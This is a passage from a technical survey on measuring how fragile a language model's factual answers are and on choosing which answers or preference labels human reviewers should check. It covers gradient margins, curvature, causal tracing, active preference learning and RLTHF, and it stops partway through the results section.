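A probe needs labelled statements for its training. A sensitivity measure needs only the model's own answer and some calculus. Let the margin m be the lead of the model's chosen answer over the runner-up, measured in the scores that the model turns into probabilities. The gradient g lists how fast this lead changes with each activation. For a small change δ to the activations h,

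m(h + δ) ≈ m(h) + g·δ.

The most damaging change points directly against the gradient. If its length is d, it reduces the margin by about d‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The answer flips when the margin reaches zero, so the smallest change that flips it is roughly

d = m / ‖g‖.

If the margin is 0.4, an answer flips at a distance of 0.2 when the gradient has length 2, and at a distance of 4 when the gradient has length 0.1. Both answers have the same lead over their runners-up, so repeated sampling could make them look equally certain, although the first is twenty times closer to flipping.

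The estimate assumes that the margin keeps changing at the same rate, a safer assumption over a distance of 0.2 than over a distance of 4. It also uses the worst possible direction, and perhaps no real rewording moves the activations that way. Hu and colleagues' argument that harmful directions depend on the input also applies here.

Distances measured in different layers or different models are also hard to compare, because activations have no fixed units. If an engineer multiplies one activation by ten and divides the weights that receive it by ten, the network gives exactly the same answers, but the gradient for that activation is ten times smaller.

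### Fisher information and local influence

Fisher information avoids the problem of units by measuring a change through its effect on the model's output. For a single weight ω and possible answers y, it is

F = Σ P(y) × (d log P(y) / dω)².

F is large when a small change to the weight noticeably shifts the probabilities of the answers. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breach in the Shield*, use it to build a measure called first-order local influence, or FI. It compares the effect of a change on the chosen answer with its effect on the whole distribution. For several weights at once, the formula is FI = gᵀF⁻¹g, where F is now a matrix and g is the gradient of −log P(chosen answer). For one weight, it reduces to

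FI = (d log P(chosen answer) / dω)² / F.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and raising a weight moves probability from A to B at a rate of 0.1 per unit. The log probabilities then change at rates of −0.2 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. F is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.11, or about 0.053, and FI is 0.04/0.053, or 0.75. A weight that only moves probability between B and C has an FI of zero, because the probability of A, the chosen answer, stays the same.

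A weight with a tenth of the effect on A and B also scores 0.75, because the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same factor. Dai and colleagues count this independence from scale as an advantage, and it does solve the problem of units. But it also means that for a single weight and a single question, FI doesn't show whether the weight's effect is large or small. FI also can't exceed (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of the chosen answer. This limit is 0.11 at p = 0.9 and 2.33 at p = 0.3, so a high score partly reflects low confidence, which repeated sampling would reveal anyway.

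Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether high-scoring weights matter. When Dai and colleagues set the highest-scoring 2–3% of weights in Qwen2-7B to zero, performance on knowledge questions fell by up to 75%, while removing 5% at random often changed almost nothing. They compared the effect only with random removal. A comparison with removing the largest weights would have been a harder test. In a related model, removing the highest-scoring 1% pushed accuracy on geography questions below chance. A model that had lost only its knowledge of geography would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so the damage probably went further.

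Dai and colleagues also ranked the numbers that represent a question's words and shifted the top 0.1% in a harmful direction. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 82.3% to 73.7%. Choosing the numbers by gradient size alone lowered it to 74.6%, and choosing them at random lowered it to 81.8%, so most of the drop came from using a gradient at all.

The advantage varied more with images. Masking the ten highest-scoring pixels cut an older model's accuracy at recognising actions from 81.4% to 32.0%, compared with 66.8% when the pixels were chosen by plain gradient. For a newer model, the two methods led to accuracies within one point of each other.

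These tests find sensitive weights and sensitive parts of an input. Dai and colleagues did not rank facts by how easily they break, but the same calculations could give each question a score.

### Loss curvature and rare facts

A model can also lose facts when its weights change, for instance during later training, and questioning it in its current state doesn't test for this directly. Curvature is one way to study this. Training reduces the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Once training has settled, moving the weights a distance d in some direction raises the loss by about ½cd², where c is the curvature in that direction. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by only about 0.005 if it is 1.

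*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier evidence that memorised examples have sharp curvature. Each one tends to be sharp in its own direction, so the sharpness fades when curvature is averaged over many examples. A hypothetical direction with a curvature of 100 for one example in a thousand and zero for the rest averages 0.1, while one with a curvature of 5 for every example averages 5. Directions that serve only a few memories therefore look flat across a whole dataset, while directions that many examples share look sharply curved.

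Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of weights in OLMo-2-7B, an open model, from about 20 million tokens. They then removed the flattest directions from three layers and measured how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
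| Answering factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The model could still read a source and find the answer in it, so the loss on factual questions came mainly from weaker recall. The loss varied widely between kinds of fact. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. Rarer relations generally lost the most accuracy, although the researchers only approximated each relation's frequency, using results from a related model.

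This agrees with earlier findings that less popular facts tended to have low Neighbor-Consistency Belief scores and that edits involving rare terms were more likely to disappear in later training. Rare facts may depend on weight directions that little else uses, which would make them vulnerable when training changes those directions.

The removal was much cruder than ordinary fine-tuning, and it also made the model slightly worse at predicting text in general. It didn't produce a fragility score for each fact, but Merullo and colleagues found that tasks whose activations interacted more strongly with the flat directions tended to lose more accuracy. The strength of this interaction could be computed for a single question without knowing the right answer. How well it would predict the loss of individual facts is unknown.

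### Tracing a fact to a layer

Causal tracing, a method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), looks for the places in the network that carry the information behind a particular answer. It compares three runs of the same question:

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally, and the researcher saves its activations at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name, which usually makes the right answer improbable.
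3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites the activations at one token and layer with the saved ones and lets the later layers continue from there.

The researcher repeats the third run for each place in turn. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* expresses the result as the share of the lost probability that returns:

recovery = 100 × (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted).

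In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, but the noise reduces this to 0.001. If restoring one place in the network raised the probability to 0.5, it would recover 54% of the lost probability.

In the original experiments on GPT-2 XL, the right answers to 1,000 questions had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run. Restoring the most effective activations at the last token of the subject's name brought the average back up to 19.5%. A single layer can have this effect because its activations contain everything that the earlier layers have added. One layer's separate contribution makes little difference, so to trace these contributions researchers restore a window of neighbouring layers at once, which makes the resulting map rather blurred.

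Tracing needs a verified answer and a model that already gets it right. It also doesn't measure fragility, since a robust fact and a fragile one could both have a strong effect in one layer. Its main appeal is that if a fact sits in a particular region of the network, that might be the best place to correct it.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this idea and found almost no support for it. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one. They then used the editing method ROME to replace each correct answer with a false one, trying nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, a rise from 0.1 to 0.91 scores 0.81/0.9, or 0.9.

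Tracing was a poor guide to where edits would succeed. In layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits to the layers that ROME and a related method normally change also worked, even though many facts appeared to be stored elsewhere.

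The ROME results alone may not show much, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report the same pattern for other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and for other models and measures of success.

They also designed a version of the editing problem to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Tracing predicted success to some extent there, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

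A likely reason is that each layer adds its contribution to a running total, so a strong enough change at one point may override what other layers contribute, wherever the original fact came from. Finding the source of an answer is then a different problem from finding a good place to change it.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, argue that tracing examines how the model recalls the old answer, even though the editor wants it to produce a new one. They therefore compared how highly the old and new answers ranked at each layer by converting that layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The model normally does this conversion only after its last layer.

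In LLaMA-7B, the old and new answers diverged at two stages on average across 10,000 prompts. In the low layers, the old answer rose in the ranking at the end of the subject's name, while the new one barely moved. In the middle layers, both rose at the position where the model makes its prediction, so Shi and colleagues saw no need to edit there. In the lower part of the high layers, the old answer became more probable while the new one slipped back. Shi and colleagues therefore edit both the low and high layers, and report better results than existing methods with anywhere from one to 10,000 edits.

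This finding is consistent with that of Hase and colleagues. Shi and colleagues use averages to choose the same range of layers for every edit, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to choose the layer to edit. Both results fit the view that some layers are generally better to edit than others and that tracing each fact adds little. The improvement may also come partly from changing more of the network. For someone with a limited budget, the sensible choice is to pick good layers once for each model rather than trace every fact before correcting it.

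### Tracing the model's judgement of its own knowledge

A model can also judge whether it will be able to answer a question. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), Fu, Wu and colleagues measure this judgement by asking the model, yes or no, whether it can answer correctly, and computing P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). They add noise to the subject and restore activations as in ordinary causal tracing, but look for the places where restoring activations brings back this judgement instead of the answer.

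In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, the strongest effect came about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas earlier work had traced facts to about one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues don't take this difference as proof of a separate mechanism, and the dispute over editing supports their caution. But they found that training on facts mostly changed the early and middle layers, while training on the judgement mostly changed the late ones.

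Teaching a model new facts can make its judgement score less reliable. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts and measured how well the score separated questions that the model could answer from those that it couldn't. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the separation got worse in six. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, barely better than guessing. Training the judgement afterwards raised the AUC to 0.790 and kept nearly all of the accuracy gain. An internal score that works before a round of corrections may therefore need recalibrating before the next one.

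### Using internal scores to choose what people review

Internal scores would be most useful where questioning the model takes a lot of computation or can't detect fragility. Computing the distance m/‖g‖ takes roughly one forward and one backward pass and needs no verified answer, while Neighbor-Consistency Belief needs many samples and verified answers. Curvature could help a developer who is about to retrain a model choose which known facts to recheck afterwards. A truth probe needs labelled statements to train on, but can then score any number of new ones.

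None of the studies above tested whether such a score predicts which of a model's individual answers will change when a user rewords the question or disputes the answer. Repeating the experiment by Xu and colleagues with m/‖g‖ as the ranking score would test this directly. Comparing the results with those from Neighbor-Consistency Belief and a simple popularity rating would show whether access to the weights improves the predictions.

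None of these studies used an internal score to choose items for people to review. Dai and colleagues used their score to protect sensitive weights while merging two models, which raised average accuracy from 52.4% to 53.3% with the simplest merging method. Fu and colleagues propose that when their score indicates a model can't answer a question, the question should go to a stronger model or a document search. It could go to a person instead, but this approach would miss confident errors, because the score would indicate that the model can answer those questions.

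## Deciding which items a person should see

A fragility score shows which answers are likely to break, but the most fragile answer is often not the best one to review. The reviewer may not know the right answer either, or the question may rarely come up. Ranking by uncertainty also misses the model's confident errors, because it puts them at the bottom of the list.

### What a review is worth

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. It is an illustration, not a formula from the research literature. Suppose that the reviewer's answer replaces the model's answer whenever the question comes up again. Let e be the chance that the model is wrong and r the chance that the reviewer is right. Before the review, each future answer is right with probability 1 − e, and afterwards with probability r. The gain per answer is r − (1 − e), which is the same as e + r − 1. Multiplying by reach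 and subtracting the cost of the review gives

value = reach × (e + r − 1) − cost.

Leaving out cost, three items might compare as follows.

| Item | Chance the model is wrong | Chance the reviewer is right | Reach | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.95 | 100 | 15 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.95 | 60 | 21 |

Ranking the items by chance of error gives the order A, C, B, while ranking them by value gives C, B, A. The model is right only half the time on A, but the reviewer gets A wrong three times in ten and only ten future answers depend on it. The model is already right four times in five on B, yet reviewing B is worth more than seven times as much as reviewing A.

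The value is measured in extra correct answers, so the cost must be too. If a review costs as much as three correct answers are worth, A has a value of −1 and nobody should review it. A team that is short of hours should also compare items by value per hour. If C takes a reviewer three hours and B takes one, C yields 7 correct answers per hour and B yields 15, so the team should start with B.

The value is also negative when the reviewer is less reliable than the model. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would do harm by overwriting answers that are right 95% of the time. This can easily happen on difficult items, where reviewers, like the model, make more mistakes.

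This model omits the value of stabilising a correct but fragile answer, such as Llama's polar bear answer. There, e is close to zero when the question is asked plainly, so the formula gives no reason to review it. Measuring e across users' actual wordings and contexts would capture part of this value, but not the benefit of making a fact more likely to survive later training.

A team has to estimate all three numbers. It can roughly estimate reach from usage logs and r from past reviews. Most published selection scores leave both out and focus on the model's uncertainty or on how much it would learn from a label.

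### What a comparison teaches a reward model

A preference label changes the reward model, which then scores many other replies differently. The usual scores for selecting comparisons therefore estimate how much the reward model would learn from each one.

In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and the reply. Let x be the list of differences between the features of two replies, and p the probability that a person prefers the first reply. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the comparison adds

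p(1 − p) · xxᵀ

to the Fisher information about the weights. Here, Fisher information measures how precisely the labels determine the weights. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. If the features differ equally in both cases, an even contest is nearly three times as informative as one that nine people in ten would decide the same way. The differences x matter as well, since two replies that differ only by a comma reveal very little about the weights even at p = 0.5.

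The simplest selection rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the comparison whose estimated p is closest to 0.5. Other rules pick the comparison with the most uncertain difference in scores, or the one whose label should most reduce uncertainty about the weights.

The information in a label also depends on who gives it. Some researchers add a reliability number β for each annotator, so the probability of preferring the first reply becomes σ(β(r_A − r_B)). An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random. The information about the weights then becomes β²p(1 − p) · xxᵀ. When the scores of two replies differ by 0.5, a label from an annotator with β = 2 is about 3.3 times as informative as one from an annotator with β = 1. A selection rule can therefore choose the comparison and the annotator together, although Liu and colleagues note that many versions assume each annotator is equally reliable on every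 subject.

### D-optimal design and its refinement

The information from each possible set of comparisons adds up to a matrix, and ranking the sets requires a single number for each matrix. D-optimal design uses the matrix's determinant as that number and picks the set with the largest determinant. This is equivalent to making the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

Suppose there are only two features and each comparison tests one of them, with a difference of 1. The determinant is then the information about the first feature multiplied by the information about the second. Two evenly matched comparisons on the first feature give 0.5 × 0 = 0, while one on each feature gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. D-optimal design selects one comparison on each feature because testing only the first would leave the second feature's weight unknown.

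Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this criterion is designed for the wrong goal. A reward model mainly needs to predict the winner of each comparison, which doesn't require knowing every weight precisely. If the first reply is clearly ahead, it hardly matters how far ahead it is. They therefore score each comparison by the uncertainty about the lead minus the size of the estimated lead. Three invented pairs show how the two criteria differ.

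| Pair | Estimated lead of the first reply | Uncertainty (±) | Plausible range | Uncertainty minus lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

A rule based only on the width of the range picks pair 1, although the first reply wins at every value in that range. Uncertainty sampling picks pair 3, which is close to a tie but already well measured. The new score picks pair 2, where the winner is unclear and the estimate can still be improved.

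Zhao and Jun also analyze a theoretical extreme case with 100 unrelated comparisons, of which 99 have a true lead of 1 and one has a true lead of 0.1. Selecting by width alone spreads the labels almost evenly, so every comparison receives as many as the hardest one needs. That takes on the order of 10,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Selecting by the new score takes on the order of 200, because the easy comparisons receive no more labels once their winners are clear.

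The new score's advantage was smaller in the experiments on real preferences. These used Anthropic's public collection of comparisons between helpful and harmless replies, with labels requested in batches of 50 and results averaged over 50 runs. The new score did well throughout, while D-optimal design did well early on and then stalled, and uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up later. Each reward model was then used to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models, used as judges, favoured the new score's choices over those of all five rival methods, though some differences were within the margin of error.

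In these tests, Zhao and Jun trained only the final scoring layer on top of a small frozen language model, using existing human labels. They do not establish how much a better reward model improves the language model trained on it. Evidence is mixed on how many labels such scores save in practice.

The new score also assumes that every comparison has a real winner. The number of labels needed to find the winner grows as one over the square of the lead, so a lead of 0.01 takes about a hundred times as many labels as a lead of 0.1. But when the lead is that small, choosing the worse reply does little harm. A team could reasonably stop collecting labels once the plausible range contains only negligible leads, whichever reply is ahead.

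### Uncertainty that a label can remove

An estimate of p = 0.5 may mean that people are evenly divided, or that the reward model has not yet learned what they prefer. More feedback can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty, but p(1 − p) is 0.25 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

An ensemble can help to tell them apart. It consists of several reward models that developers train separately, for example from different random starting points. If H(p) is the uncertainty of a yes/no event in bits, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), then the expected information from a label about which member is right is

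H(average p) − average H(p).

Suppose every member gives p = 0.5. Both terms are 1 bit, so the difference is zero. Whichever reply the person picks, all the members predicted it equally well, so the label carries no information about which of them is right. Now suppose half the members give 0.1 and the other half give 0.9. The average is still 0.5, so the first term is still 1 bit. But each member's own uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, so the label carries about 0.53 bits. If the person picks the first reply, the odds shift to nine to one in favour of the members that gave 0.9.

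The calculation depends on the members making different mistakes. Copies of one reward model always agree, so the score is zero for every question. Members that share a base model and a set of labels may also share mistakes. If they all give 0.5 when the true figure is 0.9, the score is still zero, even though fresh labels would reveal the error.

### Why a batch needs variety

People label items in parallel, so a team has to choose many items before any labels arrive, rather than retraining the reward model after each label and then choosing the next comparison. Taking the 50 items with the highest individual scores works poorly because similar items have similar scores. The batch could consist of 50 versions of one question, and the first label might make the other 49 nearly useless.

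D-optimal design avoids this when it fills a batch one item at a time. Suppose the information so far is 0.1 for each of the two features in the earlier example. An even contest on the first feature raises its information to 0.35 and multiplies the determinant by 3.5. A second even contest on that feature would multiply it by only 1.7. A contest on the other feature would multiply it by 1.9 even at p = 0.9, so it should come next despite being more predictable. The program can assemble the whole batch in advance because these calculations don't require knowing how people will answer.

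*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses this approach to let people judge a batch in parallel. Its agents learn from comparisons between whole sequences of actions, so the paper supports the method in general but offers no evidence about facts in language models.

Zhao and Jun show how choosing items without variety can fail. They generated 100 artificial comparisons, 60 with large leads and 40 with small leads that all tested nearly the same thing. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on the 40 close comparisons and learned little about the other 60. Even after 20,000 labels, it had reliably settled far fewer comparisons than the other methods.

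For factual questions, a simpler way to get variety is to group the candidates by fact and send one item from each group. The reviewer then supplies each answer once, and training can apply it to every wording that failed. A D-optimal batch may also contain strange items that no user will ever encounter, because the determinant rewards unusual differences between replies and doesn't account for reach. Giving more weight to items that resemble real use would reduce this risk.

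### Errors that score as safe

Nearly all of these methods give a confident error a low score. Its p is close to 0 or 1, its semantic entropy is close to zero, and ensemble members may all agree on it. If reviewers see only the highest-scoring items, they will never see this error, and there will be no label to show that its score was wrong.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how common such errors can be. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course asked OpenAI models hard science and mathematics questions, repeating each one 50 times. On the four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

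GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, and in about 37% of all cases it was both wrong and above the 80% mark. A team that reviewed only the answers below that mark would therefore have missed about seven in ten of the wrong ones. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was about as accurate but less consistent, the team would have missed a little under half of the wrong answers.

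GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the questions are much harder than most that people ask, so the error rate doesn't show how often models are wrong in ordinary use. Ding also found that a few reference answers looked ambiguous or wrong. But a smaller test of newer Claude models had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 science questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

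Running the question again with another prompt would not have been enough, because on 28% of the science questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, even though they wrote their own prompts. Changing the order of the options had more effect. In a check on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of them. Shuffling the options is therefore an easy way to change some answers that stay the same under repeated prompting, although Ding doesn't report how many of the unstable answers were wrong.

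### Asking other models

If a model repeats the same wrong answer, a different model may still give another one. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score. They measure how similar two replies are in meaning, from 0 to 1, and calculate

- own disagreement = 1 − the average similarity between the model's own replies;
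- total disagreement = 1 − the average similarity between its replies and those of other models;
- the gap = total disagreement − own disagreement.

Suppose that one model always names Sydney as Australia's capital and the others always name Canberra. The model's own disagreement is 0 and total disagreement is 1, so comparing it with the other models gives a gap of 1, the highest possible score. With repeated sampling of that model alone, its answer would look perfectly safe.

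Hamidieh and colleagues interpret own disagreement as noise and the gap as uncertainty about the choice of model. This division can mislead for facts. If every model generates a new made-up date each time someone asks for Kalai's birthday, own disagreement and total disagreement are both close to 1 and the gap is close to 0, even though a person could supply the date with a single label. Total disagreement is the better selection score because it is high for both the Sydney example and the birthday.

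Experiments by Hamidieh and colleagues support this. They tested five small models on ten tasks, and kept the number of replies equal by comparing ten from one model with two from each of the five. On every task, total disagreement was better on average than own disagreement at separating right from wrong answers. AUC improved most, by 0.15, on questions that require combining several facts. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they set aside the 20% of answers with the highest scores and measured accuracy on the rest. It was 69.0% with own disagreement, 61.8% with the gap alone and 70.2% with total disagreement.

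Total disagreement raised the AUC on short factual questions from 0.59 to 0.70 with GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. Even at 0.70, a wrong answer ranks above a right one only seven times in ten, so a reviewer would still have to read many correct answers.

A second model can also read the answer instead of writing its own, which takes less compute because no extra replies are needed. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, a 2026 paper, treats an answer as suspect when the second model assigns its words a low probability. This method requires access to the second model's probabilities, and unusual phrasing could presumably make a correct answer look suspect.

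Comparing models works best when a question has one correct answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ a lot, and Hamidieh and colleagues found that this difference was a poor guide on a summarisation task. A more serious problem is that models share mistakes. Ding found that on 10 of the 14 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they picked the same wrong option. Chance would have produced about 5 such matches, given how often each model picks each option. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models were wrong on 6 of the 46 questions in this comparison, though some of those questions may have faulty reference answers. The numbers are small, but they suggest that agreement between different companies' models doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

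### Listening to users

Users sometimes catch errors that every model misses, because they know the subject or have tried the advice and seen it fail. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether users' remarks help models correct their replies. They used a language model to extract critical remarks from real conversations with chatbots, then asked two models to revise each criticized reply, once with the remark and once without it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the remark and 70% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

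The results on real conversations are less certain than they appear. A language model judged whether each revision addressed the user's remark, and its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human checkers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A revision can also follow a remark and still be incorrect.

A second test avoids most of this uncertainty. The researchers inserted known errors into good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect. Human agreement with the verdicts was much higher (0.81). Feedback that explained the correction raised Gemini's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. Telling Gemini only that something was wrong raised it to 89.7%, so even a thumbs-down may provide some information.

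However, every answer in that second test was wrong, so the test could not measure how a mistaken complaint affects a correct answer. The chemistry model that Aneesh and colleagues tested abandoned many correct answers after such complaints. It is therefore safer to use user reports to decide which answers a reviewer should see than to treat the reports as corrections.

The reports need sorting, because a language model judged only 47.9% of the critical remarks relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest reflected personal wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. Leaving the sorting entirely to a language model is risky, because models have trouble recognising corrections they could not have made alone. In real conversations where Gemini 3 Flash wrote one revision with the user's remark and one without, and only the revision with the remark solved the problem,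 Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that revision just 34% of the time.

All the revisions happened while the models were answering, without further training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test this. Reports also come only from users who notice an error, so code that crashes will probably attract more complaints than a wrong date in a biography, which most readers have no reason to doubt.

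### Searching for failures and auditing at random

A team can also search for confident errors. Specialists might ask about popular misconceptions, people with similar names, or facts that changed recently. A program could look for contradictory answers, or the team could adapt the loop that Zeng and colleagues built to search for prompts that change an answer. A good search finds more errors per hour than checking answers at random, but only where the searchers thought to look. Thirty errors in a hundred deliberate attempts don't measure how often the model is wrong in ordinary use, and some of the errors may have almost no reach.

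A random audit can catch errors that nobody thought to look for. The team reserves part of the budget, perhaps a tenth, for answers drawn at random from real use, whatever their scores. Common questions turn up more often in this sample, so errors that affect more people are more likely to be reviewed.

However, most audited answers will be correct. If 5% of confident answers are wrong, an audit of 100 finds five errors on average. If the audit finds none, the true rate could still be around 3%, since a 3% rate would produce a sample of 100 with no errors about one time in twenty. Audits are therefore better for estimating how many confident errors there are than for finding each one.

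Reviewer mistakes also matter a lot when errors are rare. If 1% of 10,000 audited answers are wrong and the reviewer gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, the reviewer would correctly flag 95 errors and wrongly flag 495 good answers, so about five of every six flags would be false. A second opinion on the flagged answers is therefore worth getting before anyone changes the model.

An audit can then correct the estimates used in the value formula. If a model repeats an answer 98% of the time, a naive estimate of e is 0.02. With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the gain per answer is −0.03, so a review has negative value. If an audit shows that 10% of such answers in some subject are wrong, the gain becomes 0.05. For an answer with a reach of 1,000, a review would then add an expected 50 correct answers before costs, more than for any of the three items in the first example.

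## Sending people the machine's probable labelling mistakes

Most checks in a random audit confirm correct answers. For labelling tasks, such as choosing the better of two replies, there is a way to find likely mistakes with less human checking. A language model labels every item, a second model learns from those labels, and people check the items whose labels don't fit what the second model has learned. The studies below apply this approach to learned judgements, such as which reply people prefer or whether an advertisement breaks a policy, rather than to facts.

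### Ranking the machine's labels

*RLTHF*, a 2025 paper from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, applies the approach to preference labels. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. Its process starts with pairs of replies that nobody has labelled:

1. GPT-4o reads each pair, together with a short description of the task and a list of criteria, and chooses the better reply.
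2. The researchers train a reward model on these choices.
3. For each pair, they calculate Δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected), the lead that the reward model gives to GPT-4o's choice.
4. They rank the pairs by Δ, plot the values as a falling curve, and mark two points where Δ changes sharply. Labels above the upper point, the "elbow", are probably reliable. Labels below the lower point, the "knee", are doubtful.
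5. They reverse the labels at the very bottom of the ranking without asking anyone.
6. People label pairs from just above that bottom group, as far as the budget allows.
7. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the more reliable machine labels, and the process repeats from step 3.

A reward model can disagree with labels from its own training data because it mostly learns patterns that many pairs share. Suppose GPT-4o picked the politer reply in 950 of 1,000 similar pairs and the ruder one in the other 50. The reward model would learn to favour politeness, so those 50 pairs would get a low or negative Δ. Pairs can also rank low because neither reply has a feature that clearly affects the reward model's score. Given enough training, a reward model could memorise all 1,000 labels and the ranking would lose its value, so the researchers use the version that best predicts held-out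 labels.

The reflection point, the boundary for automatic reversal, is the negative of the elbow's value. If a lead of 2 is enough to trust GPT-4o's choice, a lead of 2 for the other reply should be enough to overrule it. With an elbow at 2 and a knee at 0.5, four invented pairs would be handled as follows.

| Δ | Place in the ranking | What happens to the machine's label |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Above the elbow | Training uses it |
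| 1.0 | Between elbow and knee | Training uses it only if it is far enough above the knee |
| −1.0 | Between knee and reflection point | A person replaces it, if the budget allows |
| −3.0 | Below the reflection point | A program reverses it |

With automatic reversal, a human reviewer becomes most useful where about half of the machine's labels are correct. Suppose 20% of the labels in one part of the ranking are correct. Reversing them all would make 80% correct, so even a perfect reviewer could add only 20 percentage points. Where 55% are correct, reversal would lower accuracy, and a perfect reviewer could add 45 points.

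*RLTHF* doesn't send people the pairs between the elbow and the knee, because the machine is probably right on just over half of them and the researchers consider reviewing them inefficient. By the calculation above, those pairs could be among the best uses of a reviewer's time, but the calculation assumes that people can label them correctly. Many may be near-ties on which reviewers would also disagree.

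### Giving corrections enough weight

A few thousand human labels can easily disappear among tens of thousands of machine labels. *RLTHF* counters this by repeating each human label in the training data and leaving out machine labels near or below the knee. The reward model then minimises

loss = −Σ wᵢ log σ(Δᵢ),

where Δᵢ is the lead of the reply that the current label favours, and wᵢ is the number of times pair i appears. By default, w is 4 for a human label, 1 for a machine label that stays and 0 for one that the researchers leave out.

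Suppose 100 pairs all depend on the same point and the machine labelled 40 of them correctly. If the reward model can't distinguish these pairs, the probability it gives to the right reply is the share of their training labels that are correct. People then check ten typical pairs and correct the six that are wrong.

| Training data | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Probability of the right reply |
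|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only | 40 | 60 | 0.40 |
| With the ten human labels | 46 | 54 | 0.46 |
| With each human label repeated four times | 76 | 54 | 0.58 |
| With repetition, and half the other machine labels left out | 58 | 27 | 0.68 |

The reward model still scores the wrong reply higher when the corrections are the only change. Repeating the corrections makes it score the right reply higher, and leaving out some of the machine labels widens that gap.

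Both settings can be too high. In tests, repeating each human label four times worked better than repeating it eight times or using it only once. Heavy repetition makes the reward model fit too closely to the pairs people reviewed, and it also repeats any mistakes the reviewers made. Leaving out many machine labels helps at first, when a lot of them are wrong, but later it mainly reduces the variety of the training data. *RLTHF* therefore recommends starting with high values for both settings and lowering them as human labels accumulate.

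The researchers also ran the process on a random quarter of the data and used the final reward model to label the rest. With the same number of human labels, running it on half or a quarter of the data gave better results than running it on all of it, probably because the corrections made up a larger share of the labels. An eighth of the data may contain too little variety.

### Results on two preference collections

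The researchers tested the method on two public datasets. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of comparisons between chatbot replies, has about 161,000 training pairs. TL;DR has about 93,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries. Preference accuracy is the share of separate test pairs on which the reward model scores the preferred reply higher.

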